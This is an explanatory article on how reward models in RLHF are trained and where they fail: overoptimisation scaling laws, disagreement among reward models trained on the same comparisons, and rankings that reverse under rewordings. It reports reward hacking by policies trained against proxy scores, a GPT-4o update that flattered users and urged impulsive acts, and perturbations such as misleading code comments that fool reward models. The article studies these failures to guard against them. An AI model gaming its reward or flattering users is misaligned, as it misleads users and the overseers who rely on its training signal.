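# Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning from human feedback and inconsistent reward models

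## How a reward model is learned and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare pairs of responses and pick the one they like better. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any response a numerical score, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. The method suits tasks such as summarising an article, where nobody can write a formula for quality but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one.

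A reward model's scores are estimates, and they are inconsistent in several ways. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can rank new responses differently. A single reward model can reverse its ranking after a rewording that preserves meaning, and the people who supplied the comparisons often disagree with one another. Uncertainty-aware RLHF is a family of methods that estimate how reliable each score is and use that estimate when training the language model, often by lowering the reward for responses with uncertain scores. These methods all modify one standard procedure. The language model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and the model from which training starts is called the reference policy.

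### From a comparison to a score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the procedure to Reddit posts. They first trained a language model to imitate summaries that posters had written of their own posts. For each post, they then collected summaries from several sources, including that model, and showed them in pairs to paid labelers, who chose the better one. They released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. Their reward model began as a copy of the summarising model with an extra final layer that turns the network's internal state into a single number.

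Take one comparison. The prompt x is a Reddit post, A and B are two summaries of it, and the labeler picks A. Suppose the reward model, partway through its training, gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1. The usual bridge from scores to human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A a logistic function of the gap between the two rewards:

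P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Each additional unit multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

The training loss, in the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the person actually made, averaged over the dataset:

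loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

Since the labeler picked A, the loss is −log 0.88, about 0.13. If the labeler had picked B, it would have been −log 0.12, about 2.13. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, and the push on the gap is proportional to the probability that the reward model gave to the response the labeler rejected. A label that contradicts the 88% prediction therefore pushes about seven times as hard as one that agrees with it.

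The label records which summary won, but not by how much. The size of the gap in reward depends on how often each kind of summary wins across similar comparisons. If labelers choose summaries like A over summaries like B 88% of the time, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2. If they always choose summaries like A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the gap grows until training ends or the network reaches its limits.

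Adding 100 to both scores makes them 103 and 101. The gap is still 2, so the predicted probability and the loss do not change. The constant can also differ from one prompt to the next. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when the difference between them depends only on the prompt, and they prove that equivalent functions give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. Comparisons between responses to one prompt therefore teach a reward model only the differences between those responses' scores, not whether a summary of one post is better than a summary of another.

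Two reward models can give the same response scores of 3 and 103 and still agree on everything that the comparisons determine, so a difference in raw scores may not indicate disagreement. Researchers choose a zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. This fixes one constant for the whole dataset, but the separate constants for each prompt still depend on how training went.

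### Training against the score

With the reward model finished, the policy trains to raise its scores, at a price for moving away from the reference policy. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy, the aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is a response that π generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The number β sets the price. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained.

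This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy gives each response a probability equal to its probability under the reference policy times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, so the probabilities add up to one. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the policy, because it multiplies each product and Z(x) by the same factor.

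Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often and no other response. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 2 in A's favor, the new policy produces A 88% of the time, which is also the rate at which the reward model predicts that people prefer A. With β = 0.5 the figure is 98%, and with β = 4 it is 62%. If the reward model overrates a response by 2 points, then at β = 0.5 the optimal policy makes that response's odds against any correctly scored alternative e⁴, or about 55, times what they would be with the correct score.

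Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Stiennon and colleagues instead used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates responses, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more probable in small steps. In direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy and substituted that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Z(x) then drops out because it depends only on the prompt, so they could train the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO still has a reward model, but it is implicit in the ratio between the policy and the reference policy.

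A simpler way of using the scores requires no further training. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence from the reference policy is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000 (with natural logarithms). For years papers stated this expression as the exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound and gave a small counterexample. Let a model have two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n grows, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the expression increases without limit. For long responses the correction hardly matters, because the expression is nearly exact as long as the same text is unlikely to turn up twice among the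 n draws. They also showed that the selected response beats a fresh draw from the reference policy, by the reward model's own scoring, at most n/(n + 1) of the time. That is already 80% at n = 4, so most of the improvement in win rate comes early.

### Overoptimization

Both PPO and best-of-n search for responses with high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model is wrong about it. The harder the search, the more the reward model's errors matter. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one reward model with different KL penalties, then asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. The summaries improved under light optimisation but got worse under heavier optimisation, even as the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.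 OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, which describes the same project, gives an example in which a 28-year-old asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. The overoptimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends in abuse.

Human judgements are too expensive to map such a curve in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against a proxy and used the gold model to measure the true quality at every stage.

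With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and gold reward measured from a starting value of zero, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. In both formulas, α sets the initial gain and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero, no better than the untrained policy, at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, so the descent is slower. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they checked it up to n = 60,000. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula cannot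 be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their curves peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same result, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. The KL penalty, the standard defence, did not improve the gold reward available at a given divergence. It affected the gold score much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

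Gao and colleagues explain the two constants by different kinds of error in the proxy score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Selecting on the proxy then selects partly for quality and partly for favourable noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Such noise makes gains smaller than they look but never makes further optimisation harmful, so it affects α and cannot account for the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. An uncertainty estimate can help most here, because a reward model ought to be least certain about responses far from anything people compared.

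The experiment left out a second gap, between the labels and what people really want, because the gold labels were correct by definition. Human labels can be wrong, and Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

Their constants were fitted to GPT-3 models and are now out of date, but the same rise and fall has appeared in very different settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of a gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted those results well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, so the evidence for a downturn is stronger than the evidence for either exact shape. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the same pattern across RLHF, DPO and selection among finished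 responses. For best-of-n, there are also theoretical results. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that the method suffers from reward hacking once n is large, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect reward too far must reduce true quality.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) clarifies the role of data, which Gao and colleagues could not reduce to a clean law. It models the quality of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of n draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and choosing it produces a KL divergence of roughly log n, which accounts for the early square-root rise in the measured curves. The amount of data also limits the gain, because M comparisons involve at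 most 2M responses and no method can knowingly pick a response better than the best of those. The attainable gain therefore grows like the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL budget. Constants aside, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by a factor of only about 1.4.

They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the square root is supported more by the theory than by this fit. They used no human judges, and instead of running reinforcement learning, they reweighted responses that the reference policy had already produced.

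### Learned rewards in current practice

A learned reward model is now one source of reward among several. A program can check a mathematical answer or run tests on code, and reinforcement learning can use the result just as it would use a learned score. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point when contrasting such methods with DPO, which needs preference data. A language model can also act as the judge, sometimes with a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) classes selection by such judges with best-of-n, as optimisation of a proxy score, so replacing the reward model with a judge does not remove the problem of optimising a proxy. Developers also combine these sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on many weighted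 reward signals, which together cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. Automatic checks can settle some questions of correctness, but assessing helpfulness and tone still requires somebody's judgement or a model of it.

OpenAI wrote that account to explain a failure. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began to withdraw it three days later. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Users rated single responses rather than comparing pairs, but the fault is still the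 familiar one of turning an often useful signal into a training target. The checks before release did not catch the problem. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the trial with a small group of users looked good. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal used in the training.

In a later case, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins from GPT-5.1 onwards. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward signal for the optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but too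 late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model can be uncertain about a comparison for two reasons. The first, epistemic uncertainty, comes from a lack of data, and more feedback could reduce it. The garbled gymnastics summary is an example, because the reward model had learned from a narrow range of summaries that did not determine how to score a string of misspelt insults. Comparisons that included such text would probably have resolved the uncertainty quickly.

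Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the judgements themselves, and collecting more data does not reduce it. Suppose that 60 labelers in 100 prefer a terse summary and 40 prefer a fuller one. A perfect reward model would score the terse summary higher by log(60/40), about 0.4, and more labels would not change that difference. In some experiments, Aouad and colleagues introduced this kind of variation by drawing each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% then differed from the ones that the gold scores alone would have produced. The peak gain still grew with the amount of data in much the same way, because more comparisons gave a better estimate of the underlying rewards even though each new label was as unpredictable as before.

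The Bradley-Terry probability expresses only aleatoric uncertainty. A prediction of 50% may mean that people split evenly over two familiar responses, or that the reward model was trained on nothing like either response and its scores happen to be close. More labels would help only in the second case, but the probability is the same in both. One way to tell the cases apart is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same comparisons and check whether their scores agree.

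## Reward models trained on the same data that disagree

A finite set of comparisons never fully determines how a reward model will behave. If longer answers usually won because they were more informative, a network that rewards length and a network that rewards information would both predict people's choices, but they would score a long, uninformative answer differently. Which of the two a training run produces can depend on arbitrary details, such as the network's random starting weights.

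Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it yields models that do about equally well on held-out examples like their training data but differ on other inputs. The term comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) applied it to reward models. Underspecification is a problem for reward models because training a policy against one produces text unlike anything in the comparisons the reward model learned from.

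### Differences that change a ranking and differences that do not

The scores that four reward models give to three answers to one prompt show which differences matter:

| Reward model | A | B | C | Predicted chance that people prefer A to B | Best-of-n choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 0 | 88% | A |
| Second | 103 | 101 | 100 | 88% | A |
| Third | 6 | 2 | 0 | 98% | A |
| Fourth | 1 | 3 | 0 | 12% | B |

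The second model's scores differ from the first's only by an added constant, which comparisons do not determine and which has no effect. The third model's scores are double the first's. The ranking and the best-of-n choice stay the same, but the model predicts people's choices with more confidence, and in reinforcement learning, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient β. A developer can cancel this effect by doubling β. The fourth model ranks B above A, and adjusting β cannot correct that.

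A useful measure of disagreement should therefore not depend on offset or scale, as the variance of raw scores does. Two suitable measures are how often two models give their top score to the same answer, and rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores.

### Twenty-five reward models from five pretrainings

Eisenstein and colleagues built a set of reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The seed determined each copy's starting weights and which web text it saw, because pretraining stopped before one full pass through the corpus. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on each task's reward data, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Two tasks used human comparisons, one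 between the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues and the other between replies in a conversation, where people picked the more helpful one. The third task used labels on single examples to judge whether a news summary was faithful to its article.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, they predicted people's choices 71.4% of the time for summaries, with a standard deviation across models of 0.8 points, and 69.2% of the time for helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A developer choosing by accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one model over another.

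Equal accuracy isn't the same as agreement, though. Two models that are each wrong on 30% of comparisons could be wrong about different ones, and would then disagree on as many as 60%. To see how often the models really differed, the researchers drew n responses from a policy that had not yet trained on any reward, and checked whether two reward models gave the highest score to the same response. For summaries and the largest reward models, the rates of agreement were:

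| Responses drawn | Different pretraining | Same pretraining, different fine-tuning | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 50% |
| 4 | 62% | 74% | 25% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 6% |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | 2% |

Out of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same one highest only 39% to 45% of the time, across both preference tasks and all three model sizes. Even with only two responses, they ranked them differently in about one pair in five.

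Requiring reward models to pick the same best response is a strict test of agreement. Sixteen summaries of one post may include several of nearly equal quality, and two models that swap the best two disagree only slightly. To measure how much the disagreement matters, the researchers also took the response that one reward model had selected and had the others score it. These scores are comparable only if the models share a zero point, so during training the researchers had added a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two rewards in each comparison. The penalty pulls the sum towards zero, which fixes the free constant in each model's rewards.

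For the largest summary models, a single random response scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 responses scored 2.88 from the reward model that selected it, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. The apparent gain was therefore 2.21 on the selecting model but 1.68, or 76% as much, on the models with different pretraining. That percentage was the same for every number of responses tested, from 2 to 64.

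Gao and colleagues' account of independent noise would predict a constant share. Over this range, the quirks of a single model inflated the gain but did not reverse it. The 76% probably overstates the real improvement, because errors common to the selecting model and the other models count as gains. Larger reward models did not reduce the discrepancy either. At n = 64, the share was 80% for the smallest models and 74% for the middle size.

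Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does. While training policies to summarise, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries for each validation post every 2,000 steps and measured how well pairs of reward models agreed on how to rank them. Average agreement fell during training, most steeply when the KL penalty was weak. Throughout training, agreement was lower between reward models from different pretraining runs than between those that shared one.

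One cause is that the policy drifts towards text on which the comparisons do little to constrain the reward models. In particular, it drifts towards whatever the reward model it is trained against overrates, and another model trained on the same data may not overrate the same things. Part of the fall may also occur because the policy settles into one style and its five summaries grow more alike. Rank correlation drops when the items are harder to tell apart, even if no reward model has become less accurate. The best-of-n figures don't have this problem, because those responses all came from the policy before reinforcement learning.

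Reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed varied noticeably less than those with different pretraining seeds, although the difference narrowed at the largest model size. The same researchers later found that ensembles were more robust when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning seed.

### Ten scorers on one network

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) also measured this disagreement in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, because they wanted a variance for each reward to use in training a policy. They trained ten reward models on about 50,000 comparisons merged from open datasets. They then tested the models on the Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning parts of RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. The variance of the ten scores for each better answer ranged from 3 to 14, and its mean exceeded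 4 in all four parts. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, and adding 2 points to an answer's score can raise the predicted chance that it is preferred from 50% to 88%.

Offsets alone could produce such a number, so Banerjee and Gopalan also subtracted each scorer's score for the worse answer from its score for the better one and computed the variance of that difference across the ten scorers. Scorers that differed only by offsets would give a variance of zero. The variances were well above zero, and they concluded that the scorers differed by more than offsets.

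That conclusion is sound but limited, because the test does not rule out differences of scale. Three reward models that score the better answer 2, 4 and 6 points higher rank the answers identically, yet their score differences have a variance of 4. How much the variance matters also depends on the usual gap between good and bad answers, which the paper does not plot alongside it. If the differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, practically no reward model will reverse the ranking when the average gap is 10 points, but about 31% will when it is 1 point.

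In the paper, the ensemble ranked 95.6% of the Chat pairs correctly, and each of the ten scorers did about as well on its own. Two scorers that are each right on 95% of pairs can disagree on at most 10% of them. The scorers therefore ranked the Chat pairs almost unanimously despite a mean score variance above 4, so most of that variance must have been harmless. The ensemble's accuracy was close to guessing on Chat-Hard (44.5%) and Safety (55.9%), so the scorers may have disagreed on many rankings there, but these figures don't show whether they did.

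Calling the ten scorers ten reward models, as the paper does, is also a stretch. Banerjee and Gopalan first trained one complete reward model from Gemma-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, and stopped early. They then added ten parallel output heads, froze the rest of the network and trained the heads. Each head has 2,048 weights, and its score is a weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers the network computes for a prompt and response. The ten heads have 20,480 trainable parameters in total, while the network they share has about two billion.

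All ten heads therefore share the same pretraining and nearly all of the same fine-tuning, both of which Eisenstein and colleagues varied. Separately trained reward models could well differ in ways that these heads cannot, because no head's output can depend on a feature that the shared network does not represent.

There is also reason to suspect the opposite error. Fitting a linear head with the Bradley-Terry loss is logistic regression, which has no separate local optima, so heads trained to completion on the same comparisons should end up with almost the same score differences, whatever their starting weights. These heads trained for only half a pass through the data, and because the researchers summed the ten losses, every head learned from the same batches in the same order. Much of the variance may therefore be left over from the random starting weights. If so, it depends more on when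 training stopped than on how many different reward functions fit the data.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, repeated the analysis with the same kind of shared network and interpreted the result as genuine disagreement about preferences. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that the heads differ by more than offsets, and the practical effect is unknown. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) is more informative about how the seed affects benchmark results. It reports training a reward model with five seeds and testing each version on RewardBench 2. An average over the whole benchmark can hide considerable sensitivity to the seed, since the overall score varied by only about 0.011 while the score on one subset, which depends on resolving subtle differences in preference, varied by 0.072.

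### The influence of the base model

A new random seed is about the smallest change a developer can make to a reward model's training. Reward models in public use also start from different base models (the language models that developers fine-tune into scorers), which differ in pretraining data and design.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared ten leading public reward models by having each score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment of a word that a language model handles as a unit. There were about 256,000 possible replies for models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3.

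The raw scores were on very different scales. The average reply scored −30.4 on one model and +16.6 on another, and the variance across replies ranged from less than 0.001 to 12. Even two versions of one developer's Gemma model, both the same size, averaged −30.4 and −9.3. These differences need not matter, for the reasons above, so the researchers compared rankings with Kendall's τ. This is the chance that two models put a random pair of items in the same order, minus the chance that they put them in opposite orders.

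The models' rankings of the tokens were all positively correlated, but some only weakly. The models also ranked more than 7,000 people, things and concepts taken from Wikipedia, and the average τ between two models was 0.55. Ignoring ties, this means that two models ordered about 22.5% of pairs differently on average, close to the one pair in five on which the T5 models disagreed. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

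The base model looked like one source of these differences. A single developer had used the same preference data to build one reward model on Gemma and another on Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and the Llama version to variants of "freedom". Across all ten models, however, the statistical evidence was weak. Models had more similar rankings when they shared a base model or developer or were close in size, but once Christian and colleagues added the models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard to the regression, position accounted for nearly all of the effect. The base model kept a small coefficient of 0.05, against 0.69 for position. These factors are also hard to separate with only ten models, since the three largest were all built on Gemma and held the three highest positions.

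Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) then ran a controlled experiment, reported in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using a psychologists' dictionary that sorts words into agency (freedom, success, ability) and communion (love, family, friendship). They tested 54 versions of the question, half of them asking for the worst thing instead of the best. The experiment confirmed that public reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower as answers to "the best thing" than those built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing". The effect was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

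The same split was already present in the language models before any reward training. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma assigned different probabilities to the two groups of words, in the same direction. The researchers also used the rearrangement behind DPO. If training against a reward takes a model π₁ to a model π₂, that reward must be

r(x, y) = β · log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

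so any two language models define a reward that would convert one into the other. For tokens that neither model would ever produce, the ratio can be huge and meaningless, and they therefore weighted its logarithm by the token's average probability under the two models. On the reward that would turn a small Gemma into a small Llama, the highest-scoring reply was "Freedom", and the lowest, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love". "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of various sizes, and the gap mostly widened as the models grew.

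They then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using identical data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Changing the source of the data made little difference, but with around 100,000 comparisons or more, the gap largely disappeared. A gap that shrinks with more data reflects epistemic uncertainty. When there are too few comparisons to settle which response is better, the reward models' judgments depend on their pretraining.

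The figure of 100,000 applies only to two base models and one pair of values. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from those built on the other two base models after that much data. A public pair of Llama and Gemma reward models retained a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their developer had used a method that deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too. The experiments also trained small add-on matrices (a technique called LoRA) instead of updating all the weights, and full training might erase more of the difference. The results come from one-word answers, whereas reward models normally score paragraphs. In their 2025 work, Christian and colleagues had searched for high-scoring longer replies and found similar patterns, but only as a demonstration.

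The choice of base model affects a reward model's accuracy as well as its preferences. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 chat models as reward models on the same preference data, tuning the learning rate for each. Replacing the usual choice, a Llama 3 model, with the best alternative of similar size improved the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%. Some disagreement between reward models with different bases therefore occurs because one is more accurate, not because of underspecification, and a good test set can show which.

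The training a base model receives after pretraining also affects the reward model built from it. Ahrabian and colleagues compared reward models built from several versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, all with the same pretraining. The one built from the raw pretrained model scored 72.9, while one built from a version further trained on examples of following instructions scored 84.2. The gap was small on ordinary chat (93.9 and 95.3) and large on the Safety questions (64.7 and 84.9). Still, about half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models, so anyone who gauged uncertainty by comparing those leading reward models would often have been comparing models from the same family.

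## A single reward model that contradicts itself

A reward model's scores can be inconsistent with each other as well as with those of other models. A trained model always gives the same text the same score, but small changes to the text can reveal two opposite faults. The model may reverse its ranking of two answers when they are reworded without changing their meaning. It may also score the right answer to one question just as highly when that answer is paired with a different question. Fixing one fault can worsen the other. For example, a model that gave every text the same score would never reverse a ranking after a rewording, but its scores would be useless for telling good answers from bad ones.

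### Rewordings that reverse a ranking

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines the first fault. A reward model is unstable on a comparison if some change to the text reverses the model's preference but not people's. In one example, a user writes about feeling much better after drinking a lot. One reply suggests breathing exercises instead, and the other is glad that the user is enjoying alcohol. The reward model at first ranked the cautious reply higher. The researchers found the words each score was most sensitive to, had GPT-4o replace them with near-equivalents, and repeated this until the ranking reversed.

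A search of this kind proves that reversals exist but not that they are common. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the comparisons in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some alterations follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of every text. Others imitate everyday noise, including paraphrases, typing errors and faulty speech transcription, and the rest target code, mathematics or safety questions. The researchers didn't tune any of the alterations against a particular reward model. They tested seven models that output a score and three generative models, language models that read both answers and name the better one. All ten ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024.

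The test was whether each model still ranked the better answer first. Quotation marks slightly worsen an answer's style, which may justify a lower score, but both answers get them, so their order should not change. Most of the alterations also change the prompt, and raw scores are not comparable across prompts.

Throughout RewardBench's mathematics set, the correct solution has its result in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one has it under an "Answer" heading. For example, one question asks for the angle at B in a triangle inscribed in a circle, with AB as a diameter and an angle of 14° at A. The correct solution puts the right angle at C and gets 76°, while the wrong one puts it at B and gets 90°. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning, the accuracy of one public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, fell from just over 95% to 73%. That was the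 largest fall among the ten models, and one other model gained a point. The benchmark is partly responsible, since a model that favored boxed answers would have scored well on it without checking any mathematics.

The table gives accuracy before and after six of the alterations for that model and for a generative one from the same developer, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B:

| Alteration | Scoring model (8B) | Generative model (70B) |
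|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around every text | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced by look-alike characters | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Formats of mathematical answers exchanged | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" in the correct program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |

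Comments don't affect what a program does. Putting the same comment in both programs made no difference to these two models, but when the comments differed, both models mostly ranked the programs by their comments.

These figures understate the number of reversals. A fall from 91% to 75% means that at least 16% of the rankings reversed, and more did if some wrong rankings also became right. A rise in accuracy can also be a sign of inconsistency. Another scoring model's accuracy on code rose from 70% to 91% when every line of both programs carried the comment "# bad". However, a few of the apparent reversals may reflect a real change in meaning, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and the researchers checked only a small number by hand.

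### Training paraphrases to score alike

Wu and colleagues also tried a remedy. They trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, a set of rated responses from open-ended conversations, and had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each response y as ỹ. For a response with rating s, the loss was

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term fits the rating, and the second is a charge for any gap between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. With α set to 10, a gap of half a point costs as much as missing the rating by about 1.6 points. The table gives accuracy on the original comparisons and then on the altered ones:

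| Part of RewardBench | Standard training | With the paraphrase penalty | Fall in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% | 15.3, then 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% | 16.6, then 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% | 9.2, then 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% | 20.7, then 15.8 |

On Chat Hard, the penalty cut the fall in accuracy roughly in half, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. About half of that reduction came from a 4.2-point drop in accuracy on the original comparisons, and the rest from a 3.6-point rise on the altered ones. On Safety, the penalised model was less accurate on both, so its smaller fall is not an improvement. The researchers suggest it did worse because HelpSteer2 has no dedicated safety examples.

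The penalty helped with alterations that were not used in training. On Chat Hard, it cut the average fall under these alterations from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the fall under paraphrasing barely changed (from 6.6 to 6.4). Extra data does not explain all of this improvement. When Wu and colleagues instead added the same paraphrases as ordinary training examples, each with the original's rating, the overall fall on Chat Hard was 12.9 points.

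They then used both reward models to choose the best of 64 responses, and in some runs fine-tuned a language model on the chosen responses. Outputs obtained with the penalised reward model beat those obtained with the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama 3 70B, which had also written the paraphrases, judged the comparisons, and no people rated the outputs.

### Different questions, same score

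*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests for the opposite fault with Contrast Instructions, a set of paired prompts that look alike but need different answers. For example, one prompt asks what RAM stands for in computing and another asks what ROM stands for. A sound reward model should score "Random Access Memory" above "Read-Only Memory" for the first prompt and below it for the second. The researchers found such pairs automatically in four datasets, covering technical questions, translation, summaries and paraphrases of tweets. They measured the similarity of prompts using a language model's numerical representations and kept pairs that scored between 0.75 and 0.9, close enough to be confusing but not equivalent.

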